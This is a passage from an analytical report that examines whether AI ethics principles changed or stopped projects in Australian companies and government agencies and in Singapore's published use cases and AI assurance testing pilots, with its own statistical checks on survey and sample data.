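The paper is more believable because it reports that some principles had no effect, whereas a paper meant only to flatter the government's list would have claimed an improvement under every principle. The team decided that the system did not need to be explainable, because it posed little risk to customers, and that contestability "didn't need rigorous consideration". The limited record after the pilot is also good. IAG later said the system had sent messages to around 20,000 people without significant complaints.

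### The pilot's general lessons

The government also drew general lessons from the pilot, and Commonwealth Bank summarised them for its business customers. Companies that buy AI found they could not hand their ethical responsibility to the seller, so they depended on their own checks and on what the seller told them about training data and limitations. Companies that sell AI found it hard to manage harms once a customer controlled the system. Participants also saw a need to educate staff and to include AI in their existing risk assessments. They expected the public and regulators to press harder for ethical AI.

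Most of these lessons are about information and procedures. The lesson closest to a decision rule is that buyer and seller should consider a redesign when a system doesn't suit its intended use. The summary doesn't cover when a buyer should abandon the purchase.

Some principles were also harder to apply than others. The government's example was fairness, which is difficult to judge and measure. If a company has set a 5% limit on performance gaps between groups, a reviewer can refuse a system that performs 10% worse for one group. Without a measure, the reviewer has to rely on a sense that the system is unfair when arguing with a team that has a launch date to meet.

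IAG's team listed the possible harms, considered how they might affect vulnerable groups and found no material concerns. It launched the system and collected figures afterwards. That order is reasonable when the worst likely outcome is a mistaken text message. For a system that refused insurance claims, IAG would need the figures before launch, because otherwise customers would be harmed before it measured the effects.

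### What happened at the gates after 2021

If the pilot helped to create reviews that could stop a project, later records might name one that was stopped. In its 2023 foreword, NAB said it reviews all data analytics and AI projects from an ethical viewpoint before implementation. The bank must therefore know how many projects it has reviewed, but the foreword does not give that number or name any project the bank refused.

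The tool that NAB developed with the Australian Human Rights Commission could improve these reviews. It applies where AI is a material factor in a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Banks that decide a system falls outside this scope should record why, which would help a later investigator. But banks do not have to use the tool or follow it. It is also only loosely linked to the pilot, because NAB and the commission both trace it to a recommendation in the commission's report on human rights and technology.

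Commonwealth Bank has added many governance measures since Bill Sense. When it released a report on its use of AI, CommBank (2026) described its approach as focused on risk management and guided by its AI principles. The measures in that report include a dedicated governance forum and toolkits for teams, according to Cyber Daily. The bank has also said that safety measures "may include" ways to shut down a model that behaves unexpectedly, according to Capital Brief's *CBA considers limiting customer use of external AI*. A reader would need to know whether the bank has ever shut down a model, and whether it did so for a reason its ordinary risk rules did not already cover.

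Telstra's review process has the fullest public record. In 2024 its risk council met every fortnight and reviewed every high-impact system. The Human Technology Institute lists three outcomes: the council could approve a proposal, recommend ways to reduce its risks or escalate it to a council of executives. The list doesn't include refusal, although the executives may have been able to refuse a proposal. The risk council's monthly reports to them covered the use cases "being approved". Employees called the process essential and praised its advice. Their comments are consistent with reviewers improving projects early, but the study doesn't describe a project that they improved.

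By May 2026 Telstra had replaced the council with an AI Risk Oversight Council. The Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026) explains that the old council was too slow and inconsistent for the growing number of proposals and duplicated the work of the privacy and cyber security teams. The new council meets weekly and discusses early ideas informally, separately from the meetings where it endorses finished proposals. A team would be most likely to drop a bad idea during those early discussions, but the study reports better engagement at that stage without giving an example.

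Telstra also abolished its "medium impact" category, so every system now counts as either high or low impact, and only high-impact systems must go to the council. The study doesn't report how many medium-impact systems were moved to each category, so it is unclear whether the change made review stricter or looser. The AI risk team checks the low-impact entries monthly, which should catch some misclassified systems.

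Neither study names a refused project or counts the council's decisions. During the same years, Telstra had a company-wide goal to improve all its key business processes with AI by 2025, and the Human Technology Institute reports that Telstra met it. The council may have refused individual proposals, but it evidently did not stop the company from reaching that goal.

The clearest restriction in Telstra's record was on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Employees could not use it until they had completed Copilot training and a course on responsible AI, and more than 18,000 completed both. This grades higher than training alone would, but the restriction was mild because any employee could gain access by taking the courses. Telstra might have required the Copilot training anyway to get value from the licences, so its principles may explain, at most, the responsible AI course.

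## Checking the Australian government pilot that asked whether projects changed

Twenty-one Australian government agencies tried out a draft impact assessment built on the eight ethics principles. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on technology, ran the pilot from September to November 2024 and published its report in November 2025. When the DTA asked in a survey whether the assessment had changed the project, nine of 22 answers were yes, but the published results do not describe those changes.

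### How the assessment worked

The first three of the draft's 11 sections determined whether a project needed a full assessment. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, officials used them to document a project's purpose, expected benefits and main risks, and rated each risk low, medium or high. If every rating was low, a senior executive could sign off and end the assessment. If any rating was medium or high, the team had to continue through fairness, privacy, contestability and the other principles to section 11, where a lawyer and a governance body would review the project.

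After a medium or high rating, a team could also change the project's scope, function or safeguards until every risk was low, or drop the project. The principles could therefore change a project without anyone refusing it, because a team that wants to avoid completing eight more sections of the form has a reason to remove, say, some sensitive data. But the draft required officials to rate each risk after allowing for safeguards, so a team could also lower its ratings by describing its existing safeguards more generously. The DTA concluded that rating risks this way made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely.

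The DTA had considered that agencies might drop a project. Lucy Poole, one of its senior executives, said in October 2024 that comparing AI with other options would help agencies decide "whether to move forward with their planned use case", according to FST Media's *DTA pilots AI assurance framework with select depts., agencies*.

### What the agencies completed

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Assessments that agencies reported | 43 |
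| Ended at the threshold | 22 |
| Went past the threshold | 14 |
| Type not specified | 7 |
| Rated high-risk | 2 |
| Completed every section after passing the threshold | 0 |
| Agencies that returned a survey | 16 of 21 |
| Surveys returned | 23 |

The two high-risk projects also belong to one of the other categories. The total is slightly uncertain because the Digital Transformation Agency's breakdown by agency adds up to 42. Some of the 14 longer assessments covered low-risk projects whose teams carried on as an exercise.

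None of the 14 got through legal review. Legal teams usually need at least several weeks to give advice, and the pilot lasted only three months. Some lawyers also objected to the task itself. In emails the DTA released as *AI Assurance Framework Pilot update* (2025), Services Australia, the agency that runs welfare payments, argued that a lawyer could not vouch for a project's legality because it would depend on how well the project's staff followed the legal advice. The agency proposed asking instead whether the team had obtained legal advice and acted on it.

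A few of the longer assessments went to a governance body, but it had approved none of them by the end of the pilot. Section 11 was the form's main decision point for riskier projects, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about whether a project would ever be rejected at that point.

Some assessments may not have concerned real projects. The DTA encouraged agencies without a suitable project to try the full process on a hypothetical one, according to its messages to the tax office in *AI Assurance Framework Pilot* (2025). Using a hypothetical project is a sensible way to find confusing questions, but there is no deployment decision to change. The DTA did not report how many agencies did this.

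### The answers to question 9

Question 9 in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Post-assessment survey questions* asked whether completing the assessment had led to "any changes in your AI project or use case". The answers were 41% yes, 50% no and 9% "not applicable".

The DTA's table of results seems to leave out one survey. It is labelled as covering 23 surveys, but it reports a figure of 50%, which is impossible with 23 answers. The percentages fit 22 answers: 9 yes, 11 no and 2 not applicable. The results for another question support this. A chart shows that 65% of the 23 surveys reported newly identified risks and that one left the question blank, while the table gives 68%, which is 15 of 22.

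Nine of 22 is a small basis for a percentage. If the answers were a random sample, the Wilson formula would give a suitable 95% confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of yes answers (9/22), n is the number of answers (22) and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95%. The resulting range is about 23% to 61%. Even under that generous assumption, the data are consistent with a process that changes one project in four or one that changes three in five.

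The answers were not a random sample, because agencies volunteered, chose which projects to assess, and in five cases returned no survey. Some agencies returned one survey for several similar assessments. If we assume for simplicity that each of the 22 answers covered one of the 43 assessments, the true share of projects in the pilot that changed was between 21% (9 of 43, if none of the other 21 changed) and 70% (30 of 43, if all of them did).

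Two of Services Australia's surveys went missing in transit, and the agency sent them again in February 2025. With so few answers, losing these two could have moved the result from 41% to anywhere between 35% and 45%.

Half the respondents said the form had not changed their project, and this willingness to give the less flattering answer is one strength the survey has over the company case studies. Officials who felt obliged to praise the form could easily have reported some change. The answers to the neighbouring questions are also plausible. Fifteen surveys reported that the form had identified risks that existing processes would have missed, 11 that it had helped to manage such risks, and 9 that the project had changed. At least six surveys therefore reported a new risk but no change to the project. Some of those teams may have judged the risk acceptable, and others may have been too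 early in their work to have anything to change.

The figures don't show how much the nine projects changed. A yes could mean that a team removed a harmful feature, added a sentence to a privacy notice or gave staff extra training. Without a description of the changes, the nine answers are evidence of process changes at most.

A team whose project was cancelled could also have answered yes, but the question did not ask about cancellations separately. A team that gave up on its project might not have completed the survey. The DTA did not report any cancelled projects in its findings or data.

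Question 9 was about changes that the assessment led to, so respondents had to judge cause for themselves. The assessment also involved more than the ethics principles, and about 55% of respondents consulted a specialist to complete it. If a security expert noticed a flaw that the agency's security rules already required it to fix, the official could truthfully answer yes even though the principles made no difference.

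The survey asked everyone who answered yes to explain briefly, so the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) probably holds some of the missing information. Publishing those explanations, with agency names removed if necessary, would show whether the changes were large or trivial. When the DTA announced the report, it highlighted the newly identified risks and did not mention the answers to question 9 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

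### A recruitment tool that went through the assessment

One completed form suggests what an answer to question 9 could be based on. Services Australia filled in the *Draft AI Assurance Plan* (2024), which appears to come from the pilot and was later released by the DTA with redactions. It concerns Vervoe, a tool that scores job applicants' answers. Staff write the questions and grade sample answers, and the software learns to copy their grading. An official then decides what score an applicant needs to reach the next stage.

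Between July 2023 and April 2024, the agency ran 13 recruitment rounds that drew more than 72,000 applications, and it hired 5,000 people. The team still rated eight of the nine threshold risks as low, including unfair discrimination. It rated only the risk of damage to the government's reputation as medium, and proposed to address it by explaining the tool better to applicants.

Services Australia (2025) reviewed the same tool using its own data ethics test, which has its own eight principles, and the ratings were very different. The team's answers produced a high risk rating on three principles, and the reviewers raised two more from low to high, including fairness. They thought it plausible that digital recruitment would disadvantage older people, Indigenous Australians and people from culturally diverse backgrounds. The review also covered a video interview product, so not every concern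 was about Vervoe. The spreadsheet lists a response to each of the five high ratings and records the remaining risk as low in all five cases, although one response began by disagreeing with the reviewers.

On the pilot form, the team also ticked yes to having a way to measure fairness, and explained that it always used Vervoe alongside other methods, such as interviews. That may make hiring fairer, but it doesn't measure fairness. Comparing scores between groups of applicants would have measured it.

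The strongest candidate for a change came from the agency's cyber security team, which worried that applicants might type sensitive information into their answers. It suggested allowing only multiple-choice questions, warning applicants before they started, or both. The recruitment team wrote that it would implement the recommendations. Either measure would have counted as a design change once in place, but this was still a plan, so its grade is "nothing".

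Services Australia's *Consideration of Recruitment Tools, Vervoe and CriteriaCorp* (August 2024), a paper for the agency's ethics committee, presents the mix of question types, including written answers, as a protection against bias. Removing written answers, one of the two suggestions, would have improved applicants' privacy but made the assessment somewhat less fair. The other suggestion, adding a warning page, would have avoided that conflict. The form doesn't record which option the team chose.

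The committee paper also describes a change that the pilot could not have caused, because the paper is dated 29 August, before the pilot began. The agency had already turned off some of Vervoe's AI features, such as one that assessed how quickly applicants responded. The paper gives no reason for this.

In the same paper, the recruitment team asked for "blanket approval" of any similar tool that met a list of conditions. The released records do not show what the committee decided.

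The team's answer about security authorisation was potentially the most serious on the form. The agency had used Vervoe since 2022, but the team answered "no" to whether the system had authorisation to operate. Its fallback was to have people assess applicants on a large scale. A governance body could have paused the tool until it was authorised, but the spaces for the body's recommendations and the lawyer's verdict are blank.

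Services Australia's other released form, from the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), concerns a predictive score for welfare work items. Almost all of the answers are missing. In one surviving passage, Services Australia promises that the official who decides a case will not see the score. This is a safeguard against relying on the software, but without the rest of the form nobody can tell whether the assessment prompted it.

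### Why so few projects were high-risk

Participants told the DTA that their agencies were reluctant to pursue higher-risk AI. This could be a success for the principles if officials avoided bad projects because they expected a review to reject them.

Participants cited uncertainty about how to govern AI and manage its risks, as well as a lack of resources. Agencies also hesitated to invest in complex projects without clear criteria for showing that the projects were safe. Most of these reasons do not fit deterrence well, because the officials were complaining that they did not know what a reviewer would accept.

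Participants also feared causing unintended harm or damaging their agency's reputation. These fears match the principles more closely, but officials had other reasons for them. Robodebt, an automated scheme that began in 2016, raised more than half a million inaccurate welfare debts, according to Information Age. Officials who remember it could be wary of automating decisions about benefits even without a list of principles.

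The DTA expects clear requirements to give agencies the confidence to try more ambitious projects. If it is right, agencies should propose more high-risk uses once assessment becomes routine. If assessment deters agencies instead, the number of high-risk proposals should fall or at least grow more slowly. This would be a rough test, because better and cheaper AI will also lead agencies to propose more.

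The small number of high-risk projects in the pilot also doesn't prove that the agencies had few of them. The tax office, which completed one of its two planned assessments, had 43 AI models in production in May 2024 (a figure unrelated to the pilot's 43 assessments). Auditors found that about 74% of these models had no completed data ethics assessment that August, according to Accountants Daily's *ANAO releases audit report into ATO's arrangements for AI*. The tax office therefore had plenty of systems to assess, though the audit doesn't show how many were high-risk. The missing assessments are also hard to reconcile with the idea that ethical review was holding the agency back.

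Services Australia was also trialling models in late 2024 to flag possible fraud and prioritise potential welfare debts. Officials told a Senate hearing that they were "a long, long way from being able to deploy" anything, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*.

Agencies may have rated some high-risk projects too low. The DTA lists this as a possible reason for the low count, since officials who are unfamiliar with AI can miss its risks. In the survey, 43% of responses named the risk assessment as a particular challenge. Such mistakes could affect policy, because the pilot was partly meant to test whether the government needed central oversight of high-risk AI. The DTA found no strong evidence that it did, partly because agencies had reported only two high-risk assessments. That count is a weak reason to leave oversight to the agencies,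 because it depends on their ability to recognise risk.

### From voluntary to compulsory assessment

The revised policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds federal departments and many other agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) exempts defence and the intelligence agencies and only encourages government bodies with a separate corporate status to comply.

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) gave agencies time to prepare, with one new requirement starting on 15 June 2026 and the rest in December. For impact assessments, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* sets these rules:

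- Agencies must begin assessing new uses within 12 months of the policy taking effect, which means by 15 December 2026.
- They have until 30 April 2027 to work out which of their existing uses the policy covers and apply it to them.
- They must start each assessment at the design stage, then finish it and apply any agreed safeguards before deployment.
- A board or senior executive must oversee every high-risk use, and the agency must review it at least once a year after deciding to deploy it.

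Agencies can use the DTA's tool or build its provisions into their own process. The risk categories now depend on inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards, so a team can no longer avoid scrutiny by describing its safeguards generously at the start. An assessment that begins during design should also leave a dated record of the original plan, which the pilot's survey could not provide.

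ACS (2025), the professional body for Australian technology workers, notes that the policy exempts early experiments from assessment unless they create security or privacy risks. Most projects in the pilot were at an early exploratory stage, so many might not need an assessment today. The 41% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often compulsory assessments will change a project. Later-stage projects may carry risks that are more worth fixing, but their teams have spent more money and are less willing to change course.

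Some agencies acted before the deadline. In March 2026 the corporate regulator updated its public statement on AI to include an assessment process based on the DTA's tool, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*. The regulator also has an AI board that approves use cases.

No results of compulsory assessment appear to be public as of early December 2026, but the first deadline is still days away. The closest evidence concerns an older and much simpler duty to publish a statement about AI use, which became mandatory for many agencies in February 2025. *AI transparency in practice* concludes that these statements are harder to find than they should be, and that very few agencies linked to them as the DTA had recommended. Agencies that are legally required to complete an assessment may likewise do uneven work.

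The new rules will not automatically reveal refused projects either. Agencies must report a high-risk use to the DTA once they have decided to deploy it, so the DTA's count excludes refused projects. These may still appear in an agency's internal register, which must include every use the policy covers, but the assessment rules do not require agencies to publish the register.

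## Checking Singapore's published use cases and testing pilots

Singapore has published far more case studies than Australia, with 16 in its two compendia of 2020 and 30 from the testing programmes that followed. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), issued the compendia with IMDA. The first volume of the *Compendium of Use Cases*, published in January 2020, covered eight organisations, and the second added eight more later that year.

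Both volumes were meant to show organisations benefiting from AI, so they were unlikely to include cancelled projects. Four cases in the second volume came from AI Singapore, a national programme that builds AI systems with companies. PDPC was more explicit about these, writing that the models "exceeded the companies' expectations and were eventually adapted or deployed".

PDPC therefore chose these cases partly by their outcome. If AI Singapore had cancelled half its projects on ethical grounds, the four successes would look the same. These four make up less than 8% of the more than 50 projects the programme had started.

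VersaFleet, one of the four, doesn't fit PDPC's description. It sells software for planning delivery routes and had received a prototype that it "might potentially incorporate" into its product, but it still had to re-engineer the code. So the compendium could include an unfinished project, though this one was on its way to deployment.

The only withdrawn product in either volume is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to behave badly. Microsoft took it offline in 2016, about three years before Singapore launched its framework, and mentions it as a lesson about bias. The framework also can't have caused at least one launch, because the hospital group Parkway Pantai began using a bill predictor from the start-up UCARE.AI in November 2018, before the framework existed.

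### The choices that organisations reported

Most of the useful detail in the compendia is about how much control people keep. The Model Framework recommends that organisations consider how likely and severe any harm would be, then choose one of three arrangements. A human "in the loop" makes the final decision with advice from the AI, a human "over the loop" supervises and can take over, and a human "out of the loop" leaves the decision to the AI.

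Many organisations also described committees and training, which count as process changes. The table leaves those out and grades only choices about particular systems.

| Organisation | Reported choice | Grade | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS Bank | Staff skip money-laundering alerts that a model confidently rates as false alarms | Nothing | Less manual work |
| Ngee Ann Polytechnic | Lecturers reread applications that the AI did not select | Design change at most | The model was only 76% accurate |
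| MSD | Only selected leaders see which employees seem likely to resign | Restriction | Ordinary staff confidentiality |
| RenalTeam | Nurses keep the final say about dialysis patients | Nothing | Clinical responsibility |
| IBM | Engineers stop checking every prediction and check only high-risk batches | Design change | Faster inspections |
| Google | Approved media companies can search only for celebrities on Google's list | Restriction | Fear of bad publicity |
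| Microsoft | Customers may not use its Healthcare Bot as a medical device | Restriction | Medical law and liability |

DBS's model sorts the alerts from an older system that looks for money laundering. If the model rates an alert as very likely to be false, nobody reviews it. Staff review the less certain alerts and examine those with a high risk rating in detail. They therefore check fewer alerts than before, which was the purpose of the project. DBS considered the framework's questions about harm, but it doesn't describe changing any plan because of them. The work took almost two years and was complete by January 2020, so it probably began before the framework's launch.

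DBS may well have the missing evidence. It ran the model alongside the old system on about 4,600 alerts over four months and recorded the model's results in meeting minutes. If the minutes show that a committee rejected a looser cut-off because of the potential harm, DBS's grade would rise to design change. The bank keeps the model's details private so that criminals cannot learn to avoid it. That is a good reason to withhold the cut-off, but the bank could still disclose whether a committee ever tightened it.

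Ngee Ann Polytechnic more plausibly gave something up. In July 2019 it introduced an AI system that reads early applications to three of its schools and selects applicants for interview. Lecturers then reread the applications the system had not selected and could still invite those applicants. According to PDPC, concern for students who were not selected "played a huge part" in the decision to keep manual reviews.

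That decision reduced the time saved by roughly 333 hours, or 71%. Staff used to spend 470 hours on more than 4,000 applications, while the AI needed two hours, so full automation could have saved about 468. After allowing for the manual reviews, the polytechnic saved 135.

However, a school has good reason to keep its lecturers involved when a model is wrong about a quarter of the time, even without a governance framework. The polytechnic also does not report that it ever planned to automate the whole process. The case would be more informative if it included the number of rejections the lecturers reversed, since that would show whether the rereading changed any outcomes.

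RenalTeam, a dialysis provider, worked with AI Singapore on a model that predicts which patients are at risk of going to hospital. For a month, nurses recorded their own predictions, and AI Singapore then compared the nurses' and the model's predictions with what happened to the patients. The model's precision was 36% higher than the nurses', meaning that a smaller share of its warnings were false alarms. PDPC doesn't give the number of patients, or the number of hospital stays the model missed. As a safeguard, the nurses kept the final say, which they already had before the project.

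IBM reported a clear change, but the change reduced human review. At first, its engineers checked every prediction a model made about the quality of hardware batches. IBM and AI Singapore then agreed that the engineers would check only the batches the model flagged as high-risk. This let the engineers concentrate on likely defects, and the model had reached 85% accuracy, above its 80% target. But a reader told only that IBM "considered the level of human involvement" could easily assume that IBM had increased it.

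The framework also seems to accept reasons for reducing human involvement that have little to do with harm. Callsign, which sells identity checks, lists operating costs and poor customer satisfaction among a bank's possible reasons. Visa points out that nobody could manually review forecasts for millions of payment cards. These may be sound business reasons, but if a company can reduce human review to save money and still count as aligned with the framework, alignment is weak evidence that the framework constrained its choice.

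MSD, a pharmaceutical company, used AI to identify employees who might resign. Its team left gender and ethnicity out of the model to reduce bias, but it isn't clear that anyone had planned to include them. Leaving them out also doesn't guarantee fair predictions, because other information, such as a career break, can partly reveal an employee's gender.

### Google's limits on celebrity recognition

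Google reported the most convincing restriction in the two volumes. Its tool finds well-known actors and athletes in films, television programmes and sports broadcasts. Customers must pass a manual review confirming that they are established media companies, or partners of one, with an approved use. They can search only for people on Google's list and cannot add anyone, even for private use. Celebrities can ask Google to leave them off the list.

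Google adopted these limits on the advice of Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that assessed the tool's effects on human rights. It acknowledged that they made the tool less flexible, but considered them "needed to reduce the risk of misuse for surveillance". The ban on adding names probably cost Google some revenue, because a broadcaster might have paid to find its own presenters in its archive. But the same feature would have let a customer search for a private individual.

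The case gives a reason that matches Google's principle against surveillance that violates international norms. It is less clear what Google would have launched otherwise. The company may always have intended a narrow product for media companies, in which case the customer review changed little. Comparing the non-profit's advice with the product plan from the month before would probably settle this. Even without any principles, Google might have imposed the same limits to avoid bad publicity.

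Even if Google's principles caused the restriction, Singapore's Model Framework did not, because Google reviewed the tool against its own principles and only expressed support for the framework.

The same review led to a design change. Google found that error rates varied by skin tone and traced part of the gap to wrong labels in its test data. It switched to a skin-tone scale that dermatologists use and corrected labels by hand, which improved the model's performance. Google found the problem through fairness testing, but a developer who cared only about accuracy would also have wanted to fix it.

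### Why AI Singapore's totals don't give a refusal rate

AI Singapore had a decision gate that could stop a project on ethical grounds. PDPC describes four stages of assessment followed by a vote:

1. Engineers and business staff judge whether AI would be worth more than a simpler solution, such as ordinary data analysis.
2. Engineers check whether the company has enough good data.
3. Engineers and the company prepare a technical proposal and assess it against AI Singapore's governance and ethics rules, which closely follow the Model Framework.
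4. A committee of six senior staff reviews the application at a weekly meeting.

The management committee then votes on projects that pass. By the time of the second volume, AI Singapore had engaged more than 260 companies and started more than 50 projects. The ratio of 50 to 260 does not show that the process turned away about 81% of applicants.

That would be a mistake, because companies could drop out for many reasons. They had to contribute half the resources for a project, and the programme was only for problems that no suitable off-the-shelf product could solve. Some may have had too little data, and others may still have been waiting for a decision. The two totals also count different things, since one company could have several projects.

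The table shows three invented histories that fit the same totals. For simplicity, each company proposes one project and the totals are exactly 260 and 50.

| | History A | History B | History C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies engaged | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Left for other reasons before the ethics check | 210 | 208 | 150 |
| Refused at the ethics check | 0 | 2 | 60 |
| Projects started | 50 | 50 | 50 |
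| Refusal rate at the ethics check | 0% | 3.8% | 55% |

The right denominator is the number of projects that reached the ethics check, but PDPC doesn't give that number. AI Singapore would also need to separate proposals it refused from those it sent back for changes. If a team redesigned its project after the third stage and then won approval, that would be evidence that the rules worked, but the project would appear in the totals only as another one started.

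### Why the 2025 pilot could not show refused launches

Unlike the compendia, the Global AI Assurance Pilot used outside testers. But AI Verify Foundation reports that 16 of the pilot's 17 applications were already live, which left at most one that a company could still have decided not to launch.

Bad test results could still have delayed a wider release of the seven live applications that were in beta or open only to a limited group. They could also have led a company to withdraw a live application or add a safeguard, although 12 of the 17 applications already had one obvious safeguard, a human in the loop.

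Even a better sample of this size would have said little about how often testing stops a project. Suppose the pilot had included 17 randomly chosen applications, all before launch, and none had been stopped. If p is the true share that testing stops, the chance of seeing no stops is (1 − p)¹⁷. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

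p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

Even if testing stopped about one application in six, a sample of 17 could still contain no stops. Only one application in the actual pilot had not yet launched, and for a sample of one the same formula gives an upper limit of 95%, which rules out almost nothing. It would take 59 random cases without a stop to rule out a stop rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%.

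The testing was also limited. According to the AI Verify Foundation, participants had little time to run tests because they spent so long deciding what to test and how. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on the work over two to four weeks.

The published lessons are mainly about how to test. The four recommendations in the AI Verify Foundation's summary are to choose relevant risks, create suitable test data, examine steps inside the application and take care when using one AI model to grade another. The foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), on a public health assistant, warns that fixed test sets do not capture how real applications behave in context.

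Tests of a customer service chatbot from the company Fourtitude raised a problem closer to that of vague principles. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes a "grey zone" between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which depends on a country's culture and legal precedents. The testers also found it hard to interpret the share of attacks that succeeded without a baseline. Unless a limit is agreed, a company can have a precise score but no rule for deciding whether to launch.

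Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, shows how a pilot could be wrongly credited with a safeguard. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes a module that checks each reply before the user sees it, but presents the module as part of the chatbot's design, not as a response to the tests.

### The test at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital built an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. It extracts facts such as the number and size of a patient's polyps, then applies American guidelines to recommend follow-up. A mistake could lead to the next examination being too early or too late. The hospital hoped to use the application on a large scale without a person checking every summary, so the test concerned a decision that a principle about human oversight ought to affect.

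AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* describes a test that the hospital and SoftServe, a consulting company, designed using about 100 anonymised past reports for which medical experts had supplied the correct answers. One comparison checked eight key facts from each report, and another checked the final recommendation. SoftServe also translated the guidelines into computer code to check whether the recommendations followed from the facts. The two teams spent about 30 hours on the testing.

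The hospital and SoftServe kept the accuracy figures confidential but released some general findings. Extracting all eight facts at once, as the application did, seems to have been much less accurate than extracting them one at a time. Sometimes the application made the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong, possibly because several combinations of facts lead to the same advice. The same error could produce the wrong advice for another patient.

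SoftServe suggested adding confidence scores, with uncertain cases going to a person, and showing quotations from the original report beside each fact so that a doctor could check it quickly. Either would count as a design change if the hospital adopted it, but the case study contains only the suggestions. The hospital changed its instructions to the model during the pilot, but only to put the eight facts into a format the test scripts could read, so the grade is "nothing".

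The sample was also too small to justify removing human checks. Even if the application had made no mistakes on 100 random reports, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%, by the same formula as before. According to the case study, which mentions 1,000 documents as a target, 100 could not capture the variety of real reports. With no mistakes on 1,000, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 0.3%.

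The most useful missing fact is what the hospital did next, such as whether it kept having a doctor check every summary. It could report this without disclosing any accuracy figures. The hospital returned to the programme in 2026, but with a different application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines.

### The test at JobStreet

The sandbox that followed the pilot published 13 cases in 2026. One covered a feature on JobStreet, a recruitment site owned by the SEEK group, that tells job seekers how well they fit an advertised role. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes the test in unusual detail. The testing firm, AIDX, invented candidates in office administration, technology and hospitality, and SEEK paired them with real advertisements from April 2026.

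To find invented claims, AIDX created profiles for 100 fictional candidates and 900 reworded versions of them. It checked each claim in the feature's answers against the profile and looked for answers that changed when only the profile's wording had changed. For the bias tests, it used about 5,000 profiles. Testers copied a candidate's profile, changed one characteristic and used an AI model to judge whether the feature responded differently. They varied race, gender and sexuality, language, and the prestige of employers and education.

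The work took 44 days of staff time, 40 from AIDX and four from SEEK. Despite that effort, the bias test had several gaps:

- It did not cover age, nationality, marital status or disability.
- The case study is inconsistent about religion, which appears once among the tested characteristics and once among the untested ones.
- The test left out a separate system that decides which candidates can see the feature at all.
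- SEEK supplied the feature's answers to AIDX as files, so the testers depended on the company for the evidence they graded.

The case study contains no scores for bias, invented claims or resistance to attacks, but it does include some criticism. When testers inserted harmful text into a profile, the system often stuck mechanically to its task instead of steering away from the content. The case study also says that strict safety controls can make answers less helpful. How much helpfulness JobStreet chose to give up for safety would be good evidence of what constrains it. But the case study doesn't report a choice or any change to the feature, so the grade is again "nothing".

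### What the sandbox asks companies to publish

The sandbox's rules keep test results confidential to the company and the tester. Regulators receive them only if a participant requests it and the regulator agrees. Participants are expected to publish limited details under seven headings, including the application's design, the risks, the test methods, the practical difficulties and the effort involved. None of the headings covers what the company decided after it saw the results.

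Confidentiality probably brings in companies that would otherwise refuse outside testing. It also makes it safer for them to discover poor results, which could help users even if the public never hears about them. But it means that a case study of an application that failed badly can look much like a case study of one that passed.

Three other cases from the 2026 group illustrate this. The clearest effect was at impress.ai, which sells recruitment software. AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* describes tests of three features, one of which interviews candidates by chat without a human in the loop. For each risk, the tester, Asenion, recorded a failure and stopped testing after one successful attack. Otherwise it continued until it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was at most 1%, which takes 299 tests without a successful attack under the formula above.

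impress.ai and Asenion met weekly for four months and together spent about 220 hours on the project. Afterwards, everyone at impress.ai took AI training with Asenion's materials, and the company's product documents now list the risks of certain features and ways to reduce them. These are process changes, and at least the training is directly linked to the tester. The case study doesn't show that impress.ai added human review to its automated interviews, and it doesn't include the pass rates. A yes or no for each risk would have shown whether any attack succeeded.

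The company also had a commercial reason to make these changes. In its announcement, *Savos Featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Case Studies* (2026), impress.ai describes the test as the kind of scrutiny that large customers increasingly expect before they deploy AI. If customers would have demanded the same documents anyway, the governance framework was not needed to produce them.

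MangaChat's chatbot offers emotional support to children and teenagers, mainly aged 7 to 17, so mistakes could be serious. AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* describes tests that included 1,070 prompts designed to draw out harmful or private content. The tests also used variations on suicidal statements to check that the crisis response stayed consistent. For another test, AIDX wrote scenarios that contradicted seven policy documents, including Singapore's governance framework for generative AI, and checked whether the chatbot wrongly agreed with the scenarios.

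The tester used the text of a governance framework directly, which is rare. But a chatbot can identify a breach of the framework even if its maker ignores the framework when deciding what to launch. The case study reports neither the results nor any change to the chatbot.

AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* concludes that software from Earlybird AI, an accounting company, handled invoices and bank statements reliably, including blurred and tilted scans, in tests with about 100 documents. It gives no error rates. The software also remembers past transactions, and tests of that memory "highlighted the importance" of human oversight and layers of checks. This could mean that the testers found a weakness or only that they approved of the existing controls.

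None of these four sandbox cases reports a delayed launch, a removed feature or a new safeguard in the product, though the other nine of the 13 cases could include such a change. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists several cases where a change would matter, such as the hospital's chatbot for junior doctors and a legal research tool. Resaro tested the legal tool, and the lessons in its *Grounding Legal Research* concern how to write unambiguous questions and how to judge whether answers are complete and properly sourced.

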